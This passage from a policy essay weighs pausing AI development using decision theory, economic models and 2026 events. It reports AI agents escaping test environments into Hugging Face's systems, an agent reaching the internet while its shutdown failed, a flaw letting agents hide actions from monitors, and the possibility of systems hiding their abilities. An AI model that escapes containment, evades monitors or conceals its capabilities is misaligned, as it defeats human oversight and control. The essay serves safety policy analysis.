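If AI is dangerous, pausing leads to a loss of 81, which is the loss from the pause itself plus four-fifths of the loss from a catastrophe. With only the first two states included, pausing has the lower expected loss if the probability of the dangerous state is above 5%, the same threshold as before.

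Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 100 for continuing and 81 for pausing, so maximin favours the pause. It would do so even if the chance that AI is dangerous were one in a billion.

The precautionary principle has a mild and a strict version. The mild version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It does not settle whether a particular pause is cost-effective. The strict version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe, and in this case it leads to the same choice as maximin.

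An option's regret is how much more it loses than the best option available in the same state. The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Continuing has a regret of 19 if AI is dangerous, and pausing has a regret of 1 if AI is safe, so this rule also favours pausing.

In the third state, careful developers stop and reckless ones carry on. The catastrophe still happens, and it kills more people than it would have without the pause. Including this state raises the worst loss from pausing to 120, so maximin favours continuing. The largest regret is 20 from pausing and 19 from continuing, so minimax regret also favours continuing, but narrowly. If the loss from pausing in this state were 118 instead of 120, minimax regret would favour pausing again.

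These rules therefore depend on which states the analyst lists. The analyst has to decide that backfiring is plausible enough to include and that thousands of other possibilities are not. This is a crude judgement about probability, because the analyst can only include a state or ignore it.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Development might move to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI work from civilian companies to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is sudden and more dangerous. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes and acknowledges that a failed campaign could also do good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

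Expected value changes more gradually when the analyst adds a state. An official who gives catastrophe a 10% chance if development continues should still pause unless more than about a quarter of that 10% belongs to the state in which pausing backfires. She may not know the exact share, but she can ask experts whether it is more than a quarter.

Analysts who use robust decision-making, a method developed by RAND researchers, start from the options instead of the probabilities. They test each plan against many possible futures, find where it fails and look for a plan that performs acceptably in nearly all of them. Suppose a third option is to prepare, which means accepting a loss of 0.3 to be able to stop quickly if danger appears. The total loss is 90 if AI is dangerous, 0.3 if AI is safe and 100.3 in the backfiring state. The largest regret is 9, less than half that of either other option.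 An analyst using maximin would still reject preparing, because 100.3 is slightly worse than 100. Maximin can perform badly like this when every option has a terrible worst case.

Sarma and colleagues recommend this general approach for AI and add that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. But a robust plan isn't always available. If AI became dangerous within weeks, preparation might not be enough, and the 90 in this example would be too optimistic. The analyst also has to choose which futures to test and decide what counts as acceptable.

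### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. People who wait a year can still build, but they can't restore the wilderness once they have built on it. If they expect to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has an extra value, called option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits omits.

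A simple example shows how large it can be. Releasing a new AI system would gain 30 if it is safe and lose 100 if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. The expected gain from releasing it today is

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4

Suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the system is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the gain from a safe system from 30 to 28. The company would then release the system only if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.8 × 28, or 22.4. Releasing the system today is better than never releasing it, but waiting a year is more than five times as good as releasing it today.

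The extra value of waiting comes entirely from learning something and being willing to act on it. If the tests catch only half of dangerous systems, the expected gain from waiting is 12.4. If they reveal nothing, it is 2.4, less than the gain from releasing the system today. If Irving is right that the decisive evidence about superintelligence will come too late, this argument for waiting is weaker. A pause could still reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make systems safer.

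Supporters and opponents of a pause both appeal to irreversibility. Extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible loss. But the death of someone waiting for a cure is also permanent, and Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. A pause could also become hard to reverse if international enforcement left nowhere for AI development to continue.

If a pause turns out to be a mistake, people still alive can resume development and receive most of the benefits late, whereas nobody can correct anything after extinction. This is a reason to give extinction more weight, but it doesn't eliminate the harm of delay or show that a pause would prevent extinction.

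### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk a society should accept in return for getting richer. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, using AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones takes these numbers as illustrations. By standard estimates, Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. People should continue using the AI as long as

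value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10% / 1%, or 10, so they should start. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop when the ratio on the left reaches 10.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists represent with the number γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

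If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2. When γ is 1, increasing the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, a difference most forecasters would call small, lowers the chance of extinction that people should accept from one in three to zero.

In a second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. In the column with longer lives, AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

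| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because an individual cares as much about a death that AI prevents as one that it causes. If γ is 2, someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% risk estimate should reject AI that brings only growth but adopt AI that also doubles lifespans.

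These percentages are break-even probabilities for giving up AI permanently. A temporary pause gives up much less, so a smaller risk can justify it, provided the pause makes AI safer. Jones's models don't include a pause of this kind. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds one, but in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best length of pause. The code had sometimes chosen a length that was better than similar lengths but not the best overall. The corrected version finds that pausing is best in some of those cases.

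Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also prevents future generations from existing, should accept less risk than the table shows.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) analyse how quickly an economy should adopt a technology while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. In their main example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it by then could not switch back, and each would suffer yearly damage worth one to five times its output.

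Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The best plan is to begin with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as the risk falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years under this plan.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower even though the technology improves faster, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

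Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by taking the median forecast of existential risk from a 2022 survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubling it to allow for less severe disasters. An official therefore can't use their result as independent support for that survey.

They also assume that the number of industries using the technology doesn't affect how fast people learn about the danger. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the conclusion generally reverses if people learn by using the technology, because faster adoption then reveals problems sooner and people can respond to them. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

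Gans's argument is convincing for harms like these, because people can survive them and correct the cause. It doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it, unless smaller incidents give reliable warning first. Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't describe extinction either, since its economy continues after the disaster. Their model is also about adopting AI, and keeping AI out of hospitals and banks for decades would not prevent a catastrophe that begins inside the company developing it.

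### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares creating superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because without it everyone alive today will eventually die. His analysis is person-affecting, meaning it counts only the interests of people who already exist.

In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

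(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, so Bostrom next considers delay. Waiting lets researchers reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer people than would die during that year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for different starting risks:

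| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The rate of safety progress matters as much here as r does in the break-even formula. At a starting risk of 50%, it is best not to wait if researchers make almost no progress, and to wait more than nine years if they remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Very fast progress shortens the best wait because researchers finish the work sooner.

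Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, to get an average of 40 remaining years. The actual death rate is 0.76%, or about 62 million deaths a year among roughly 8.2 billion people, because most people are not yet old. The harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, so the model overstates this harm about threefold. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly a decade. With a starting risk of 5% and the same rate of progress, it is still best to launch immediately.

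The 1,400-year figure is also a forecast of what superintelligence would do for medicine, and nobody has observed anything like it. An assessor who demands evidence for each step towards catastrophe should also demand it for each step towards this benefit.

Bostrom's results also depend on whose interests count. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young lose less by waiting. Anyone who gives weight to future generations should usually accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. In a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, nor would he endorse it all things considered.

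In a more detailed version of the model, safety research can speed up once AGI exists and researchers can study it directly. The best plan is then often to develop AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before using it widely. This depends on developers being able to contain the finished AGI while they study it. If the catastrophe could begin during development, as it does in *AI 2027*, a pause after development might come too late.

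### The benefits that a pause would postpone

The LEAP panel, which put the risk of catastrophe several times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, has also forecast the benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth survey wave, from June and July 2026. These are the median experts' answers:

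| Outcome | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million a year | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and in the rapid scenario the median expert expects 5% in 2050. The expected gain is smaller in developing countries, where growth was 4.4% in 2025 and would be close to 6%. Some panelists thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty. The panel expected life satisfaction to barely change. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI progressed.

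A ten-year gain in life expectancy would be very large by historical standards but far below Bostrom's 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 50, Bostrom's simple comparison would justify launching it only if the risk were below 20%.

The break-even probability depends heavily on which benefits of AI are counted. The table gives it for two sizes of catastrophe, assuming that a one-year pause removes a fifth of the risk and counting only the lives of people alive today. The lower assumption for lives lost to the pause is 1.15 million, the difference in deaths from the three diseases in 2050 between the slow and rapid scenarios. The higher assumption is 62 million, based on a much more optimistic view of AI in which it would have prevented every death in the year.

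| Lives lost through one year's delay | Catastrophe kills 800 million | Catastrophe kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 million | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 62 million | 39% | 3.8% |

A 10% forecast of extinction justifies the pause in both rows, but a 0.4% forecast justifies it only in the first. If the pause removed only a fiftieth of the risk, all four thresholds would be ten times as high, and one would be above 100%.

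The low figure of 1.15 million leaves out other diseases and the benefits of economic growth, so the harm from a year's delay is probably greater if the panel is right about AI progress. But the panelists compared two worlds and did not estimate the effect of a pause. Many of them doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because weak health systems and poverty cause many of the deaths. A government could also reduce these deaths during a pause by spending more on existing medicines.

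### "The forecast is unreliable, so do not act"

Unreliable forecasts can't show that the risk is low either. An official who waits for better forecasts has in effect chosen to continue AI development, with the consequences shown in the "continue" row of the table of losses.

An unreliable forecast may still be enough to decide whether to pause. If a pause is worthwhile only when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 5%, a plausible range of 0.1% to 2% is enough to reject it, and a range of 8% to 40% is enough to justify it. More accurate forecasts would matter only if the range included 5%.

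When the range does include 5%, expected value can still be calculated. If an official thinks 0.4% and 10% are equally likely to be right, the mean is 5.2%, which is just above the break-even probability in the first example and so narrowly favors a pause. She would have little confidence in that result, and a small change in the cost of the pause would reverse it. This is a good reason to pay for better information, or to look for a cheaper measure that removes some of the same risk.

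The harms of a pause are often more certain than its benefits. Companies would lose sales, and patients would wait longer for treatments, even if AI had never been dangerous. Weak evidence of catastrophic risk therefore favors measures that do little harm and are easy to reverse, but it doesn't justify treating the probability of catastrophe as zero.

### "The stakes are vast, so any probability suffices"

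If L includes trillions of people who might live in the future, the break-even probability becomes so small that almost any forecast exceeds it. But a pause may also increase the risk in some ways. Let a be the probability of catastrophe that it removes and b the probability that it adds. The pause is worth its cost if

(a − b) × L > C

When L is enormous, C hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether a is larger than b. Someone who thinks a pause would hand the lead to reckless developers can use the same stakes to argue that nobody should ever pause. Large stakes make it more important to know what a pause would do, but they aren't evidence about its effects.

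Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for any reduction in existential risk. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on it. They argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates the best level of spending, giving no value to future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of economic output per head. The main example assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions,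 the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to COVID-19.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount is also zero if the ten-year risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, even though the catastrophe would kill everyone.

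Under Jones's rough formula, spending in this example becomes worthwhile at a ten-year risk of about 0.3%. Hubinger's estimate is more than 30 times that threshold. The superforecasters' median of 0.03% for extinction by 2050 is a tenth of the threshold, even though it covers a longer period. Jones's calculation is about paying for safety work while AI development continues, so it doesn't by itself support a pause.

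## Choosing measures and triggers that fit the evidence

Officials rarely have good figures for every term in a break-even calculation. A rougher rule is to require a stronger forecast for measures that cost more and are harder to reverse. A plausible story about how AI could go wrong may be enough to justify incident reports, but a permanent ban needs far stronger evidence.

The rule follows from the break-even formula, but that formula depends on a measure's effectiveness as well as its cost. A report that nobody reads wastes money at any probability of catastrophe. If only an expensive measure would work, a cheap one isn't a sensible compromise, so the official has to decide whether the forecast can justify the expensive one.

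Decisions to go ahead should also require stronger evidence when they are harder to reverse. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, can never recall the copies, so it should need stronger evidence of safety than a company that runs the same model on its own servers and can withdraw access the same day.

### What each measure needs from a forecast

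| Measure | Cost and reversibility | What the forecast has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and disclosure | Fairly cheap, easy to end | Serious harm is possible |
| Preparation for incidents | Fairly cheap, useful in other emergencies | Which kinds of incident are plausible |
| Release restrictions | Delay sales and benefits, easy to lift | A particular model could do serious harm |
| Conditional slowdown | Costly only once the condition holds | The indicator gives real warning, and extra time would reduce the danger |
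| Timed pause | Costly at once, but ends by itself | The risk is high enough now, and the pause would remove enough of it |
| Indefinite ban | Most costly, hard to end | The risk will stay high for as long as the ban lasts, and other countries will comply |

Even monitoring adds to a developer's computing needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing power for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. According to CIO Dive, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires technical documentation that officials can review. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% can support such rules, because these rules also help with ordinary accidents and break-ins.

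Release restrictions depend more on tests of an existing model than on long-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, so evaluators need access before it goes on sale. They add that practical obstacles may still prevent attackers from using a new ability. People who fear that a catastrophe could happen before a model is released also want limits on development.

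Sarma and colleagues also sort policies by how much their value depends on timelines. Skilled evaluators are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but strict safety requirements in the next few years make sense only if it will arrive soon. They warn that the downsides of restriction are easy to underestimate. Rules may favour large companies over start-ups or hamper defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the discoveries researchers never pursued. If this is right, the measures in the lower half of the table probably have greater downsides than they appear to.

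### The case for stopping now

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. They want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

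Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill along these lines in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

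The main argument for stopping now is that convincing proof of danger may come only from a system that is already too capable to control. If tests of today's models reveal little about superintelligence, as Irving thinks, a government that waits for proof will act too late. A ban limited to superintelligence would also let people keep the AI they already use, so they would lose only future benefits.

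This is a good reason not to wait for proof, but it doesn't show how high the risk is. A ban also has to define what it covers, and since nobody can test whether a system that doesn't exist yet would be superintelligent, the law has to name traits that appear earlier. A short list of traits may miss the dangerous system, while a long one may cover products already in use, which is the complaint in Reason's headline.

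### Limits that begin at a threshold

Other people would let development continue until a stated indicator appears. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree now on what to do if an AI system starts evading its monitors, and they take on the burden of responding only if that happens. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines levels of dangerous capability in advance and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches them.

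Supporters of a ban reply that companies can loosen their rules as they approach a threshold. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, though it promised to remain more protective than the rival. Governments have not been firmer, and Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy, even though AI passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years.

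They conclude that officials should be wary of "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. But if officials leave everything open, they will argue about what the threshold means when they have the least time. It would be better to commit in advance to a small, reversible step, such as a two-week halt and a review, and leave larger decisions to the review.

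The October 2025 statement is a conditional limit with the burden of proof reversed. Development would stop until somebody shows that it is safe, whereas a threshold lets it continue until somebody shows that it is dangerous. If nobody can show either, whether development continues depends on which default the government chose.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help even if the existential risk is negligible, and they want governments to respond faster to new evidence. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explains why restrictions on AI might increase the risk. Restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a single fault or break-in could affect everyone. They would also leave fewer defenders with good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would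 rather strengthen society's ability to absorb and repair damage, for instance by improving computer security.

In autumn 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing the company's defences. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone who installs the corrected version is safer, whatever the probability of human extinction.

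Supporters of a ban or a threshold answer that resilience only helps if people survive the initial disaster. It would not help much against a system able to defeat all organised resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody has given governments adequate grounds to expect such a system, so the dispute again depends on the steps that forecasters assume rather than observe. Resilience should still come first, because the case for it depends least on a forecast being right, but it can't replace restrictions if the alarming forecasts are right.

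### Rivals and verification

Competitors are a problem for all three positions. Opponents of a pause expect reckless developers to ignore it. When OpenAI halted some training in August 2026, Anthropic did not follow, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping altogether.

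Supporters of a pause take this as a reason for a law or a treaty. Frontier training needs large data centres and specialised chips, which are easier for inspectors to find than research ideas. But training methods keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a treaty that limits the size of training runs has to lower its limit 32-fold over five years to keep blocking that ability. By then a much smaller project could break the treaty, and such a project would be easier to hide.

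Thresholds are hard to verify too, because the best indicators are inside the companies. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported in October that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Inspectors from a rival country would presumably get less access than these reviewers.

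Resilience measures require the least verification, since a country benefits from protecting its hospitals and power grid whatever its rivals do. Anyone proposing a pause should say which rivals would have to join and how inspectors would detect cheating. Without those details, the claim that a pause would remove much of the risk is weak, even if the forecast of catastrophe is well supported.

### Writing a trigger

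A usable trigger has an indicator, someone to measure it, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a condition for ending the response. The table compares OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 with two examples from Sarma and colleagues' largely AI-drafted RAND report.

| | OpenAI's rule | RAND, software | RAND, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Signs that a model has crossed a critical security boundary | AI completes software projects alone | Share of AI research that AI has largely automated |
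| Threshold | Staff cannot show that the alert is false | Projects lasting several weeks | More than 50% |
| Who measures | Automated monitors, then OpenAI staff | Not stated | Not stated |
| Response | Pause the activity if doubt remains after 30 minutes | Revise the assumptions behind longer timelines | Revise the assumptions behind longer timelines |
| Exit condition | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

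The RAND examples are meant to prompt planners to think again, so the gaps do little harm. They would matter if a legislature copied the 50% figure into a law, because a company that did its own measurements could choose a list of tasks that kept its share at 49%.

A fuller version might read: "If an independent evaluator finds in two consecutive quarters that AI completes more than half of a fixed list of research tasks without help, the developer has 14 days to stop training more capable models. It may resume when the evaluator confirms that the developer's monitors catch at least 95% of planted attempts at sabotage." The numbers are invented, but an outsider could check whether each was met. Without a condition for resuming, a pause may continue indefinitely or end whenever commercial pressure is strong enough.

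### Has the evidence of 2026 met RAND's examples?

The software example has been met, on a generous reading. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had spent two weeks writing a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. It could build the core of the Linux operating system, and a human programmer would have needed far longer than a few weeks to write it. But Carlini had prepared tests for checking the models' work, and the models could compare their results with those of an existing compiler. Most software projects don't have such reliable ways to check whether the work is correct. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but that doesn't mean they can reliably finish projects that take several weeks.

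The research example is harder to judge, because "share of AI research" could refer to tasks, hours or decisions. One way to estimate it is to assume that automated tasks take no time and that people do the rest at their old speed. If AI makes the work s times as fast, then

automated share = 1 − 1/s

By this formula, a doubling of speed corresponds to 50% automation. METR's trial of late-2025 tools, with speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, gives 4% to 17%. The average answer in Anthropic's internal survey, a factor of 4, gives 75%, and Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold speed-up in research labour gives 90%. These figures cover different people and kinds of work. The formula also overstates automation when AI helps people work faster without taking over their tasks.

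A leading company may therefore have passed 50%, but the public evidence can't confirm it. That possibility is enough for the response Sarma and colleagues have in mind, because changing a planning assumption takes almost no effort, but it would not be enough to trigger a legal halt to training. A planner who still relies on AGI being decades away should reconsider now.

### False alarms and missed alarms

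Any trigger can stop a safe system (a false alarm) or let a dangerous one continue (a missed alarm). Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous. They can use a sensitive trigger, which catches 80% of the dangerous models and stops 10% of the safe ones, or a strict trigger, which catches 50% and stops 2%.

| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 80 | 50 |
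| Dangerous models missed | 20 | 50 |
| Safe models stopped | 90 | 18 |

The sensitive trigger may be the better choice even though more than half of its alarms are false. If a false alarm causes a loss of F and a missed alarm a loss of M, the total losses are 90F + 20M for the sensitive trigger and 18F + 50M for the strict one. The sensitive trigger is therefore better when M is more than 2.4 times F. This condition is easily met if an alarm leads to a two-day halt, but may not be if it halts a whole industry. The same indicator can therefore have a low threshold for an inspection and a higher one for a long pause.

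The rarer dangerous models are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If only one of the 1,000 models is dangerous, the sensitive trigger produces about 125 false alarms for each real one, and staff may learn to ignore it.

OpenAI has had to deal with both errors. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, by July 2026, the company had paused and reworked a model built for long tasks after limited staff use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when limited internal use resumed, the company started with deliberately cautious controls and then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

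### When the danger outruns the response

A trigger helps only if there is time to notice the indicator, decide and act before the harm occurs. OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 shows that early detection does not guarantee a fast response. An AI agent in a training run was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If the model had been able to do irreversible harm in one hour, the alarm would not have prevented it.

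According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But an hour could still pass before that order, because the August rule sets a target of 30 minutes for an alert after the monitors detect a problem and gives staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Some of the monitoring also relies on the model's written reasoning, which is not always an accurate account of the model's goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

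Governments need much longer to respond. Suppose a legislature takes a year to act on an indicator, and the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026. By the time the law takes effect, AI will be able to complete tasks eight times as long. If officials believe the danger begins with 16-week projects, they have to set the threshold at two weeks. If the legislature grants the powers beforehand and a regulator can use them within a month, the threshold can be about 13 weeks. Preparing the response early therefore lets officials wait for stronger evidence before they act.

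A threshold doesn't help if the first visible sign is the catastrophe, for example because a system hides its abilities until nobody can stop it. Supporters of thresholds must therefore argue that AI will pass through a stage when it is dangerous enough for people to notice but still weak enough to control. Barnett and colleagues expect such a stage, but Yudkowsky and Soares would not rely on it.

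### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI's August halt had two causes. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes in three weeks, all while safeguards were deliberately lowered. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

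OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave its stronger models access to tools. The episode "may be the first public example" of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

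After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own system to look for others before ending the pause. Its AI agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, also recommends structured safety documentation before any such training run continues.

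These halts show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work for days or weeks despite competition, and use the time to find faults. They are weak evidence about a year-long international pause, which would be much more expensive and would give rivals more time to catch up. OpenAI also set the condition for ending the September pause and decided when it had met that condition.

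The case for the September pause didn't depend on a forecast of catastrophe. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried researcher who puts it at 20% should both want a company to stop a training run that has escaped its restrictions. It would be a mistake to cite the pause as an admission that AI will probably kill everyone, or the quick restart as proof that it won't.

The August halt was partly a precaution. The break-in at Hugging Face had already happened, but OpenAI was also acting on a judgement about what Astra might be able to do. It held back its largest run to gather more evidence of alignment, before anything had gone wrong in that run. Even so, the danger concerned a model it was already training and testing.

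A pause based on a forecast for 2036 or 2050 has no incident to investigate or fault to repair, so its proposers have to name the specific danger they expect and the test that would show it has gone.
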